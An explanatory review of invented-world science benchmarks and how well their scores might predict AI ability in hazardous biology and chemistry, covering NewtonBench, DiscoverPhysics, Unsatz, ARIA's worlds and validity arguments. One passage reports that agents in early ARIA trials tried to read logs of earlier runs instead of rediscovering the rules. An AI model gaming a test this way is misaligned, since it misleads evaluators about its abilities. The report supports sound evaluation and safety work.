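# Invented-world reasoning tests as predictors of ability in hazardous science

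## What are invented-world science tasks, and what are they asked to predict?

An invented-world science task is a test in which an AI system has to work out the laws of a simulated world by running experiments in it. The test's designers make up those laws, or alter real ones, so that nobody can look them up or remember them. The simulation may imitate physics, chemistry, genetics or ecology. The AI system chooses the conditions of each experiment, and the simulation uses the hidden laws to calculate the readings it returns. After some number of rounds, the system submits a theory, and the testers compare it with the true laws.

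The systems under test are mostly large language models, programs trained on enormous quantities of text, which can now also run code and operate other software as "agents". Researchers built these tasks mainly to find out whether such models can do science. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) presents its tasks as a guide to building agents capable of genuine discovery. The same tasks could also be used to predict ability in hazardous science, meaning research in biology and chemistry whose results or skills people could use to cause mass harm. A model that can do research in an unfamiliar invented world might also be able to do research on an unfamiliar pathogen. How strongly the first ability predicts the second is an empirical question that is still fairly open.

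### Recall and reasoning

Researchers usually measure a model's scientific ability with an exam. A well-known one, GPQA, has 448 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, designed to be hard to answer with a search engine. People with doctorates in the relevant field get 65 to 74% of them right, and the best models get more than 90%. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats such scores as a sign of what models have learned about known science, not of what they could discover.

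A model can reach a right answer by recalling what it stored in training or by inferring it from evidence in the task, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. Sometimes the exam questions themselves are in the training data, and then even a very hard exam may test little more than memory. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists this among the reasons why scores mislead, along with the finding that trivial changes to a question, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, can shift results drastically. Changing the names should not affect a system that reasons through the arithmetic.

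Tasks that supply data and call for a formula have the same weakness if the formula is already published. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested how often models could reproduce published formulas without data. They gave fourteen models only a description of the input and output variables for 118 scientific problems, and had each model write down the published formula five times. A model counted as having memorized a formula if at least three of its five attempts matched. All fourteen models had memorized the formula for 11 of the problems, and none had for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the most formulas, at 44.1%. If a model later produced a formula it had memorized when given data, that would be weak evidence that it can discover formulas from data.

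### A gravity law with the wrong exponent

Altering the law removes the ambiguity. In Newton's law of gravitation, F = G·m₁·m₂/r², the force between two bodies grows with each mass and falls with the square of the distance r. Huang and colleagues illustrate an altered law with F = G′·m₁·m₂/r^1.5, where the force falls more slowly with distance. The constant G′ has different units from G so that the units on both sides of the equation still match. Zheng and colleagues adjust units this way in all their altered laws, so each invented world is physically coherent even though it is false.

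Suppose a model has to find this law. The testers tell it that physics here may differ from physics on Earth, and they let it set the two masses and the distance. It keeps the masses fixed, and the simulator returns a force of 8.00 at a distance of 1, 2.83 at 2, and 1.00 at 4. Newton's law would have given 8.00, 2.00 and 0.50. The force fell by a factor of 8 while the distance grew by a factor of 4, so the model calculates the exponent as log 8 / log 4 = 1.5. The testers may also have changed how the force depends on mass, so the model holds the distance fixed, doubles one mass, and checks whether the force doubles. It then submits a formula, which the testers try on masses and distances the model never saw.

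A model that recites a real law, such as one of Newton's, gets the wrong answer in a world where that law has been changed. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each real law with an altered version that has the same inputs, instruments and scoring. Its cleanest comparison uses twenty classical laws and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. With no observations, the model predicted the behaviour of the real laws, within a set tolerance, in 56.7% of attempts, and that of the altered laws in none. When it could choose its own experiments, the figures rose to 100% and 95%. More than half of its success on the real laws was therefore possible without evidence, while all of its success on the altered laws depended on the experiments.

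When a task alters a law, a model can still use algebra, the practice of changing one thing at a time, and the expectation that forces weaken as some power of distance, but it cannot recall the answer. That seems about right for a test of research skill, since human scientists also draw on their training. But this prior knowledge makes a world close to a familiar one easier than a truly strange one.

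The worlds must also stay new to the agents being tested. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), which describes invented-world trials at the British research funding agency, withholds the worlds' details to keep them out of training data. In early trials, the agents could see logs of previous attempts and sometimes tried to read them instead of rediscovering the rules, so ARIA now isolates each run from the others.

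### Why assessors of danger want such a test

AI companies, government institutes and biosecurity groups test new models for their ability to help someone make a weapon, and decisions depend on the results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections as a precaution. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company's explanation, in which Anthropic cited, among other reasons, continued improvements in knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

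A test that closely measures weapons skill can itself be hazardous, because its questions reveal what matters and its answer key reveals even more. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* says that the more closely a test follows a specific threat, the stronger the case for keeping it private, but that privacy prevents outside scrutiny. Test makers have found partial solutions. The makers of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a public set of multiple-choice questions, filtered out sensitive content before release, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). Meta's testers wrote questions about stand-in organisms, which resemble the dangerous ones but have less potential for harm, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). A test set in a world with invented biology has no sensitive content to filter. Its makers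 may still want to hide the world's rules from the models, but they can show them to an outside auditor without helping anyone build a weapon.

Invented-world tests are also attractive for assessing risks from agents that nobody has yet described. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts biological and chemical capability into tiers. At Tier 2, a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A model can reach Tier 3 by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. For known threats, a model that has learned the literature and can explain it patiently is useful to a novice even if it can't reason about anything new, so an invented-world score provides little information about that risk. A new threat has no literature to learn, and it is hard to write an exam on one because nobody has the answers. An invented world is new to every model by design, so it seems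 to be the closest available way to test how a model would handle a new threat.

An invented-world task stands in for hazardous scientific work but differs from it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) accept in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers must use safe tasks in place of dangerous ones, but warn that performance on the safe task does not always predict performance on the real one. OpenAI likewise calls its tests proxies, and adds that a pass does not establish that a model has crossed a threshold.

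### Four links from score to danger

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) expresses the general problem as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measurement, I is the inference someone wants to draw from it, and A is the set of extra assumptions needed to draw it. With few assumptions, a score supports only the modest claim that the same models would do about as well on more problems of the same kind. Anyone making a stronger claim has to state the assumptions, look for evidence for and against each, and weaken the claim where the evidence is thin.

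Between a score in an invented world and a judgement of danger there are four such assumptions.

1. Score to reasoning skill. The model earned its score by forming hypotheses and testing them, and not through a leak or a fitting routine that would work on any smooth curve.
2. Reasoning skill to success on real data. The skill survives outside the simulator, where readings are noisy, records have gaps, and the people who made them followed conventions that they never stated.
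3. Success on data to success in a laboratory. Correct analysis turns into working experiments in a wet lab, a laboratory where people do physical biological or chemical work as opposed to work on a computer. Much of that work rests on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down or cannot fully put into words.
4. Laboratory success to a contribution to harm. The model makes a difference to what a dangerous person can achieve. The usual measure is uplift: how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet.

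Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio. If 5 in 100 people complete a task with a search engine and 10 in 100 complete it with a model, the uplift is 2. A model can be very capable and still have an uplift close to 1 if its users would have succeeded without it or if they lack something essential that it cannot supply.

Prediction gets weaker with each link in a chain like this. In a hypothetical case, performance at each stage correlates at 0.7 with performance at the next, which is high by the standards of social science. If the relationships are linear and each stage depends only on the one before, the correlations multiply, and the score correlates with the final outcome at 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. Real stages may be more closely related than that, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but they may also be less closely related. The later sections test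 the links separately because strong evidence for one link doesn't make up for weak evidence for another.

### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with intelligence and personality tests, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The trial of GPT-6 Astra on altered laws shows how easily a test can measure a different ability instead. The model's predictions fell within tolerance in 95% of attempts, but it recovered the exact equation in only 1.7%. Zhao and colleagues observe that powerful models tend to fit the readings with polynomials, flexible curves that track the data without expressing the law behind them. The 95% figure is therefore the right measure of the ability to predict what a system will do, while the 1.7% figure is the right measure of the ability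 to discover laws. It isn't obvious which ability matters more for hazardous research, where a person may need a process to work without caring why it does.

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds in the settings one cares about. Zhao and colleagues' simulators add no random error, so the same experiment always gives the same reading. A model that does well there might do badly with an instrument that drifts or a cell culture that behaves differently from day to day. ARIA says its own worlds test how a model searches under controlled hidden rules, not whether it can carry out a real discovery from start to finish.

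Predictive validity is how well test scores forecast a separately measured outcome, and researchers usually give it as a correlation. A university can check its entrance exam by comparing applicants' marks with the grades they earn three years later. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar check for safe stand-in tasks. Before anyone uses a stand-in to predict performance on a distant and dangerous task, scores on it should account for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks that were not used to fit the prediction. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5, about twice the correlation left at the end of the imaginary chain above.

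A university can eventually compare admissions test scores with students' grades, but nobody can ethically collect the equivalent outcome for weapons, so researchers can validate these tests only against harmless substitutes. SecureBio ranks the kinds of evidence on biological risk, from theoretical argument through computer-based tests and laboratory uplift studies to actual incidents, and hopes never to see the last kind. It defends computer-based tests as the best cheap evidence available, but concedes that the link between performance on them and potential for harm is poorly understood. SecureBio was referring to biology tests, and the link is less direct still for a test set in a world with no real biology.

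## How do the current tests work, and how well do models do on them?

Four tests show the range of current designs. In each, a model experiments on a simulator and then submits a theory, but how much information is hidden varies. NewtonBench gives the model the relevant quantities, so it only has to find the formula that connects them. In DiscoverPhysics, some worlds contain invisible matter. In Unsatz, a newer test, the model isn't told how many quantities there are, and some of its sensors may record nothing useful. ARIA's worlds each have about five separate rules, which the model investigates with made-up instruments.

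### Altered laws with known variables

NewtonBench starts from 12 real laws, including Newton's law of gravitation, Snell's law of refraction and the law of radioactive decay. Zheng and colleagues write each law as a tree of variables, numbers and operations, and then change parts of the tree, for example by turning an addition into a multiplication or a square into a cube. One or two changes make an easy law, one or two more make a medium law, and another one or two make a hard law. Each real law has three altered versions at each level of difficulty, which gives 108 altered laws in total.

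Each altered law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the model sets the law's inputs and reads the output. In the other two, the law is one component of a larger apparatus, so the model might have to infer an altered law of gravity from the way a body moves. The prompt supplies the other equations of the apparatus. In some runs, the model can also write and execute code.

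The main score is the share of attempts in which the submitted formula has the same mathematical form as the true law, even if the constants differ. A language model judges whether the forms match, and it agreed with human experts in 98.3% of cases. A second score measures how well the formula predicts. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that the first score is stricter.

In the original 2025 trials, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right form in 75.9% of attempts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 65.4%. On hard laws inside the most complex apparatus, the figures fell to 40.3% and 16.7%. Both models are now several generations old. GPT-6 Astra's 95% on the altered laws of SCIGAME is a better guide to current ability, although it measures accurate predictions rather than correct formulas.

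Noise was a serious problem for the 2025 models. When Zheng and colleagues added random error of just 0.0001 to the readings, GPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped by 12 to 16%. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) reran all 324 tasks with newer models but without noise, so it's still unclear whether newer models have overcome this problem.

In the 2025 trials, a code interpreter raised the score of the weak model GPT-4.1 from 5.8% to 18.9% but lowered that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that strong models used the code to polish a formula that already fitted fairly well, and so stopped looking for the right one. They call their evidence suggestive rather than causal, but the later tests contain many examples of the same behaviour.

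### Particle worlds with hidden matter

DiscoverPhysics has 22 worlds of moving particles, and the model has to find the law that governs their motion. In one world, the force decays exponentially with distance. In another, it alternates between attraction and repulsion, and in a third, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones. Wiemann and colleagues tell the model nothing about the forces or hidden particles. They have published 11 worlds and keep the other 11 private.

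The model gets up to 16 rounds of experiments. In each round it places test particles, chooses how they start and when to measure them, and receives noisy measurements of their positions and velocities. It can also have a program fit the constants of a candidate law. At the end it submits a short written explanation and code that predicts the motion. To pass, the model must predict the motion of unseen particles with an average squared error of less than a tenth of the variance in that motion. Its explanation must also score at least 9 out of 10 on a rubric written by people and applied by another model, Claude Opus 4.6.

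In results from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds in a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 scored 21.7% and 36.4% on the same measures, up from 0.9% and 4.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Wiemann and colleagues used the default reasoning settings and regard the scores as lower bounds.

Scoring both prediction and explanation mattered because GPT-5.5 had the lower prediction error of the two leading models, but Claude Opus 4.7 had slightly better explanations. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after about four rounds, while its predictions kept getting more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as GPT-5.5 tending to settle on a law early and then refine its constants.

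Two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in the world with the alternating force show how much can depend on one choice of experiment. In the first run, the model noticed that the velocities of its test particles rose and fell, measured them over longer periods, and found the law after four rounds. In the second, it guessed from the early motion that the force was constant in time and fell off as 1/r. It then measured over shorter and shorter periods, which were too brief to reveal the alternation, and submitted the wrong law with 11 rounds unused.

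The models did worst where something was hidden. In the world with ten invisible particles, neither leading model proposed that they existed. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. In another world, it still explained the physics well when the random error was ten times the standard level, and it planned repeated runs to average the error out. In a world with two particles, though, its explanations became much worse once the error passed about four times the standard level.

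A low score can understate how well a model reasons, because some of the failures had little to do with scientific reasoning. Wiemann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the public-world runs in which the two leading models predicted badly. In 8 of GPT-5.5's 20 such runs, the main problem was code that broke down when particles came very close together. In the world with an inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 identified the correct force in four of five runs but failed because its code mishandled a particle that passed straight through the source.

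### Worlds with an unknown structure

The test in *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) requires an AI system to supply the "ansatz", physicists' term for the trial form of a model that a scientist has to choose before fitting any numbers. The system must decide which quantities exist, which of them are hidden, how they interact and how the sensors record them.

A generator writes each world as a small program of equations, starting from a secret random number. The worlds are divided into 20 kinds, called domains, with four worlds in each. In most domains, the generator throws out any world that matches one of 300 named laws. The prompt contains a two-sentence description of the setting, a list of sensors and controls, a price list for experiments, a budget, and a warning that some sensors may be uninformative. An uninformative sensor might record pure noise or a delayed copy of a real signal.

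The model buys experiments and writes candidate theories in the same small programming language. A fitting routine then finds the best coefficients for each theory without using any of the budget. Since every model uses this routine and none can run its own code, weak programming affects the results less than in DiscoverPhysics. To set the budget, the testers tried different sets of experiments and found the cheapest one from which the routine can recover the true coefficients. The budget is between 2.5 and 4 times the price of that set, so anyone who finds the right structure can solve any of the worlds, provided the fit starts near the right coefficients.

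The testers score only the last theory submitted, on experiments that the model never saw. These come in up to three groups: starting conditions or settings outside the ordinary range, interventions such as holding one quantity fixed, and runs up to ten times longer than usual. In worlds without randomness, the error for a group g is

E_g = average of (RMSE / n)

where RMSE is the root-mean-square gap between the predicted and true readings of one sensor in one experiment, and n is the spread of that sensor's readings across the group (their standard deviation plus 5% of their mean absolute value). The average covers all the experiments in the group and all the informative sensors. The error for the world is that of its worst group, E = max(E₁, E₂, E₃), and the model solves the world if E < 0.1. If a population had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.40 across a group, for example,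 n would be 0.45. A typical error of 0.03 would then pass, at 0.067, and one of 0.05 would fail, at 0.11. In worlds with random behaviour the testers compare the predicted and true distributions instead.

This condition is much stricter than the one in DiscoverPhysics, although both limits are 0.1. DiscoverPhysics compares squared errors with the variance, so its limit corresponds to a typical error of about 0.32 standard deviations.

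### An ecology world with two hidden resources

In one of the worlds, the prompt describes a small controlled ecosystem with two recorded populations. The model can set the nutrient inflow rate and has a budget of 243 units. The ecosystem also contains two hidden resources, which the prompt doesn't mention. Each population grows on one resource, which the other population depletes, so they compete only through what they consume.

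GPT-6 Astra bought 18 experiments. One was a standard run, at 2 units. Five started from populations it chose, at 3 units each, and two used a different nutrient flow, at 10 each. In two more, it suddenly added to one of the populations, at 6 each. In four, it held one population fixed, at 8 each, which cuts the feedback through that population to show how it affects the other. The last four, at 14 each, allowed longer runs and a wider range of starting populations.

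The model used another 105 units on seven assays, each of which gives the exact value of one hidden quantity at one moment. Requesting a hidden quantity that doesn't exist returns nothing but still uses up units, so the assays also showed that there were exactly two hidden quantities. By the end, the model had used 242 of its 243 units.

As the data came in, GPT-6 Astra called the fitting routine 32 times and compared theories with one hidden resource against theories with two. In the theory it submitted, x and z are the populations, r and s are the hidden resources, and u is the nutrient flow:

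dx/dt = 0.356·x/(0.947 + x) + x·(r − 1.239)

dz/dt = z·(s − 0.372 − 0.141·z²)

dr/dt = 0.080·u − (0.130 + 0.012·x + 0.009·z)·r

ds/dt = 0.028·u − (0.199 + 0.012·x + 0.009·z)·s

In these equations, each population grows faster when its own resource is plentiful, the nutrient flow replenishes both resources, and both populations deplete both resources. The last part is wrong, since in the true world each resource is depleted by only one population. The theory still passed, with E = 0.091. Its typical error, as a share of the spread, was about 2.5% on the data the model had bought and 9.1% on the hardest group of hidden tests. Four of the nine models Ji and colleagues tested solved this world.

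### Why the hidden tests go outside the sampled range

Over a narrow range, many different formulas give almost the same numbers. A formula with the wrong terms can therefore match all the data a model has collected once the fitting routine has adjusted its coefficients. Outside that range, the fitted coefficients no longer compensate for wrong terms, so the accuracy of the formula's predictions depends on which terms it contains.

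V4.1 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, provided a clear example in another ecology world. Its first theory contained a term, −0.054·b³, that pulled the second population, b, down whenever it grew large. Its final theory replaced that term with one that depended on the nutrient flow. The change cut the error on the data the model had collected by 76% but raised the error on the hidden tests from 0.29 to 126.

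At the lowest nutrient flow, the final theory was db/dt = −0.427·b + 0.441·b². For a population of 0.5 this gives −0.10, a slow decline. For a population of 2 it gives +0.91, and growth then speeds up without limit. The tipping point is 0.427/0.441, or about 0.97, and the population never got that high in the model's runs at that flow. One hidden test used a different flow, for which the tipping point was 1.8, and started the population near 7.3, so the theory wrongly predicted runaway growth.

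In worlds without randomness, about half of the final theories that ran but failed had matched the model's own data to within a typical error of 0.1.

Passing the hidden tests is good evidence that a theory predicts well in new conditions, but weaker evidence that the theory is true. Only 6 of the 230 successful theories had exactly the same terms as the true program, and 25 had the wrong number of hidden quantities. But about three quarters of the successful theories had the right network of influences, compared with 43% of those that failed, so the score measures more than curve fitting.

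### Enough data, wrong structure

GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models solved between 17 and 24 each, and the differences among them were too small to be meaningful. These totals depend considerably on the limit Ji and colleagues set for counting a world as solved. At a limit of 0.3, close to the one for prediction in DiscoverPhysics, GPT-6 Astra would have solved 66 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 59. The two would still have ranked first and second at any limit between 0.02 and 1.

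Unsatz provides the best evidence on whether models earn their scores by reasoning or by fitting curves, which is the first assumption behind inferring danger from a score. Ji and colleagues gave nine conventional fitting and equation-finding methods up to three sets of data for each of the 64 worlds without randomness. Together, these methods solved 14 worlds, while the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, solved 39 and 31. But the models' advantage came entirely from worlds that change over time. In the 16 that don't, the conventional methods solved 10 and the two models solved 9 each, so solving those worlds is little evidence of reasoning.

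Textbook knowledge didn't help much either. Of the 34 final theories that matched a known nonlinear law, such as a standard predator-prey model, only 2 passed.

When a model failed, it usually had enough data. Ji and colleagues took the experiments from each of the 490 failed investigations and fitted the true structure to them, leaving its coefficients open. The result passed the hidden tests in 268 cases (55%). In another 180, it passed only when the fitting routine started from the true coefficients. In the other 42, the data were inadequate. Swapping structures and data between models supported this. In worlds that GPT-6 Astra had solved, GPT-6 Astra's structure passed with a failing model's data in 193 of 210 cases, while the failing model's structure passed with GPT-6 Astra's data in only 11 of 197.

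Hidden quantities explain only part of the difficulty. When Ji and colleagues had four models repeat 18 worlds with every hidden quantity visible, successful attempts rose from 8 to 17 out of 72. In one world, a network of twelve measured nodes, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek's model both found all sixteen connections. GPT-6 Astra solved that world, but DeepSeek's model gave the connections the wrong mathematical form, and its error was about ten times GPT-6 Astra's.

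The models were also poor at ignoring uninformative sensors. In worlds that had them, the models tried to predict at least one in 115 of 127 final theories, despite the warning in the prompt.

### Reusing a mechanism in a second world

Ji and colleagues used sets of three worlds to test whether models can take a mechanism found in one system and try it in another, as scientists often do. The first world and a related world share a mechanism, but it acts on different quantities and appears among different equations in each. A control world is identical to the related world except that a different mechanism replaces the shared one. After a model had investigated the first world, fresh copies of it investigated the other two. Some copies started with no information about the first world, some with the theory produced by the first investigation, and some with the first world's true program.

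Copies that held a correct program for the first world solved the related world in 15 of 42 cases, compared with 5 of 64 for copies without one. In the control world the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64, so the benefit came from the shared mechanism and not just from seeing a well-written program. A wrong theory did not help, as copies that inherited one solved the related world in 1 of 29 cases.

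The experiment covered only four sets of worlds, and the models failed in nearly two thirds of cases even with a correct program. It also measured whether a finding carries over when it is already written down in a convenient language. It can't show whether the skill carries over from invented worlds to real ones, which is what someone assessing danger needs to know.

### Separate rules and made-up instruments

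Albert, ARIA's framework, can run on different language models. It assigns separate roles to explore the world, propose hypotheses, choose which to test, and run the experiment. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. The five worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, and Albert has three to six instruments in each.

Two language models read the submitted theory and vote on how many of the rules it contains. Partly correct rules get no credit, and false ones carry no penalty. ARIA runs each model three times in each world and counts only the best run. Ignoring false rules and counting only the best run are both generous choices, since a model can pad its theory with guesses and needs only one lucky run. In DiscoverPhysics, where the effect of extra attempts is known, three tries instead of one raised Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate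 from 26.4% to 43.1%.

In June 2026, GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics world, and those worlds had some rules that no model found.

In a second test, Alloy, Albert has to mix 40 base compounds, which interact in unexpected ways, into the best possible material, and it loses points for every experiment. It doesn't need a theory, so its position is closer to that of someone who wants a product and doesn't care why it works. ARIA ran each version of the system 50 times and found surprisingly little benefit from letting it write code or save notes on strategy between runs. When it could write code, it sometimes produced a useful optimizer but other times got caught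 in a long debugging session.

ARIA acknowledges that neither test covers real discovery from start to finish, that the instruments are simulated, and that the benchmarks are small compared with the breadth of science. It also raises the concern that worlds built with the help of language models might accidentally favour those models. Since the worlds are secret, outsiders can't judge how hard the five chemistry rules were.

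### One skill or several?

Unsatz has enough worlds to show how uneven the results are. These are nine of its 20 domains, with the number of worlds solved by the two leading models and by all nine models together.

| Domain | What the model has to work out | GPT-6 Astra (of 4) | Claude Fable 5.1 (of 4) | All nine models (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction–diffusion | Reactions and rates of spreading | 4 | 4 | 34 |
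| Delay | Delayed feedback and its time lag | 4 | 4 | 31 |
| Spectroscopy | Peaks under four settings | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Causal | Dependencies under intervention | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Ecology | Two hidden resources | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Mechanics | Forces and couplings | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Twelve-node network | Directed connections | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Metrology | One hidden response, two sensors | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Kinetics | Reactions with hidden chemicals | 1 | 0 | 1 |

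ARIA concludes from its uneven results that it measures different mixtures of exploration, abstraction, experimental control and persistence, rather than one general reasoning ability. The results from Unsatz mostly suggest that there is one general ability. Ji and colleagues split up the variation in whether a model solves a world. About 53% came from some domains and worlds being harder than others for every model. Only 6% came from particular models being unusually good or bad in particular domains, and this share should be much larger if models had distinct scientific talents. GPT-6 Astra also came first, or tied for first, in each of the six broad classes of world.

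One would expect that if a single ability separated the models and the worlds differed only in difficulty, but also if several abilities improved together because companies train their models in similar ways. The data don't show which explanation is right. Individual reversals, such as the one between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in ARIA's worlds, are weak evidence for separate abilities because they rest on very few runs. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 repeated 20 of the Unsatz worlds, 22% of the outcomes changed.

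Differences in difficulty matter more than the number of abilities for predicting performance in real science. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, which were all within physics, average accuracy ranged from 54% for the speed of sound to 18% for an advanced law of quantum statistics. For heat transfer, average accuracy fell from 68% when the law stood alone to 3.3% when it was part of the most complex apparatus. Zheng and colleagues argue that their findings should extend to chemistry and biology because scientists in every field isolate variables and derive relationships between them, but these differences within physics give reason for doubt.

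The scientific label on a world is an equally poor guide to its difficulty. Two of the Unsatz domains in the table describe chemical reactions. In one, the substances spread through space as they react, and the models solved nearly every world. In the other, the substances react in a vessel, some of them unmeasured, and the models solved one world in 36 attempts. A test of GPT-6 Astra on invented chemistry could therefore give a score of 100% or 25%, depending on which four worlds it used.

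## Which parts of real research do the tasks capture, and which can they not?

An invented world's scientific label is also a poor guide to which research skills it tests. A physics world with a broken instrument may resemble a chemist's daily work more than a chemistry world in which the model only has to fit a few rate constants. It is more useful to go through a research project stage by stage and check whether the model has to do each part.

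### A comparison made for schools

Science teachers have the same problem, because they want classroom exercises to teach the reasoning scientists use. In *Epistemologically Authentic Inquiry in Schools*, Chinn and Malhotra (2002) compared such exercises with actual research. In one of their simple tasks, taken from a middle-school textbook, pupils fix a metre stick to a table so that it extends past the edge, hang weights on the end and measure how far it bends. The textbook names the single cause and the single effect, and very little can go wrong.

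Their contrasting example is a fermentation experiment that Buchner published in 1897. He ground up yeast, strained out all the intact cells, and added sugar. The liquid still fermented, so he proposed that a chemical from the yeast was responsible, although nobody could see it. Any step between the grinding and the fermentation might have had another explanation, so he ran many more experiments to rule out the alternatives.

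Chinn and Malhotra listed eleven features of authentic science, such as choosing one's own variables, looking for flaws in the method and reading other scientists' reports. The 468 textbook tasks they examined averaged fewer than 0.5 of these features. Another 26 tasks, which psychologists and education researchers had designed, averaged 2.9. Many of the 26 were computer simulations and were forerunners of today's invented worlds. In one, people fired particles at shapes on a screen to work out the rule behind the particles' motion.

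Current tests of AI systems capture more of these features. By a rough count, the Unsatz ecology world has five or six of the eleven. The model has to work out which quantities matter, follow several at once, measure intermediate ones, devise controls that aren't obvious and propose a mechanism it can't see. The warning about useless sensors arguably also gives it some reason to doubt the method. The model doesn't choose its own question, read anyone else's research or combine studies of different kinds.

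The count measures resemblance to research, but Chinn and Malhotra did not check whether people who do well on more authentic tasks become better researchers. Some features surely matter more than others. The framework works best as a checklist, since a score provides no direct evidence about a skill the test doesn't require.

| Stage | What a researcher does | How well invented worlds test it | What better design could add |
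|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Picks a problem that is worth solving and looks solvable | Not at all for the main question, partly for smaller ones | Free exploration before the model learns the goal |
| Reading the literature | Finds, compares and doubts other people's results | Hardly at all | A generated literature |
| Forming hypotheses | Proposes causes, including unseen ones | Well, within the simulator's vocabulary | More varied mechanisms |
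| Designing experiments | Chooses what to vary, control and measure | Well, although the list of controls gives hints | Irrelevant controls, requests in free text |
| Carrying out experiments | Does physical work on real materials | Not at all | Breakdowns and delays, but no real handling |
| Reading instruments | Turns raw signals into values worth trusting | Partly | Noise, drift, faulty sensors, raw signals |
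| Finding out why something failed | Tells a wrong idea from a bad sample, tool or step | Partly for wrong ideas, hardly for the rest | Silent failures that damage the sample |
| Deciding when a result is good enough | Sets a standard of proof and stops | Partly, to a standard the designers set | Hidden standards, questions with no answer |

### Choosing a question and reading the literature

None of the textbook tasks let pupils choose their own research question, and only 12% of the researchers' tasks did. The AI tests also set the question, since the prompt tells the model to find the law or the rules. This omission matters less for hazardous research than for science in general, because someone who wants to cause harm already has a goal. That person still has to decide which obstacle to tackle first and when to abandon an approach. Invented worlds test smaller choices of this kind, since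 the model decides what to find out next.

A bigger gap is that an invented world normally has no literature, because nobody has studied it before. Chinn and Malhotra point out that scientists read to learn the usual settings for their equipment, what to control, what to measure and which conclusions their colleagues will accept.

*Alien Biology*, a proposal for generating imaginary biologies, comes closest to filling this gap. The designers would encode thousands of processes from Earth's biology as formal structures and train generative models on them. The models would then produce organisms with metabolic cycles and feedback loops but no real molecules. A layer called the "skin" would add invented names and partial descriptions in ordinary language, to stand in for a biologist's background reading. The names might fit each part's function or mislead, and the designers could vary how much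 the descriptions reveal. Tasks would range from predicting which organisms will fall ill to curing them.

The proposal reports no results. Its descriptions would also come from a generator whose designers know the true answer, whereas scientists writing real papers are still trying to find it.

### Forming hypotheses and designing experiments

Invented worlds work best here, and one test shows that the approach can also work with real biology. In *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) built SciGym from 350 published mathematical models of biological systems, taken from a public collection that covers cell signalling, metabolism, gene regulation and epidemics. They replaced every name with a random four-character code and deleted all the reactions, which the AI system has to recover. In up to 20 rounds, it can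 change the starting amount of any substance, see how every substance's concentration changes over time, and analyse the results with code.

Duan and colleagues tested six models, released between October 2024 and April 2025, on the 137 smallest systems. Their main score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed reactions that are right with the share of true reactions found. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.34 when it only had to name what each reaction consumes and produces, and 0.18 when it also had to name the modifiers, substances such as enzymes that change a reaction's speed without being used up. Newer models would probably do much better, but the difference between the two scores is still informative because finding a modifier takes a deliberately designed experiment. A model can often discover what a reaction consumes just by watching. To find a modifier, it has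 to change the amount of one substance and check whether a reaction between other substances speeds up or slows down.

A test can include many experiments and still not measure skill in designing them. Lorup (2026), in *Openhagen Worlds*, checks for this in 27 kinds of simulated puzzle and laboratory task. For each kind, Lorup wrote an "oracle", a program that tracks every hypothesis still consistent with the evidence. Lorup then ran every permitted experiment in a fixed order and let the oracle interpret the readings. This procedure solved 98 to 100% of cases in the tasks about telling rival mechanisms apart, so a model that fails those tasks has a problem with analysis. It solved only 2 to 28% of cases in the tasks about inducing a hidden rule, so success in those depends on choosing the right experiments.

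Simulations also reveal part of the experimental design. Chinn and Malhotra observed that a computer simulation usually makes the learner set a value for every variable that the program treats as relevant. Someone growing real seeds may never think about how deep to plant them, but having to enter a depth in a simulation suggests that it might matter. A list of controls gives an AI system the same kind of hint. Designers can weaken the hint by adding controls that do nothing, or by letting the system make requests in its own words.

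### Carrying out experiments and reading instruments

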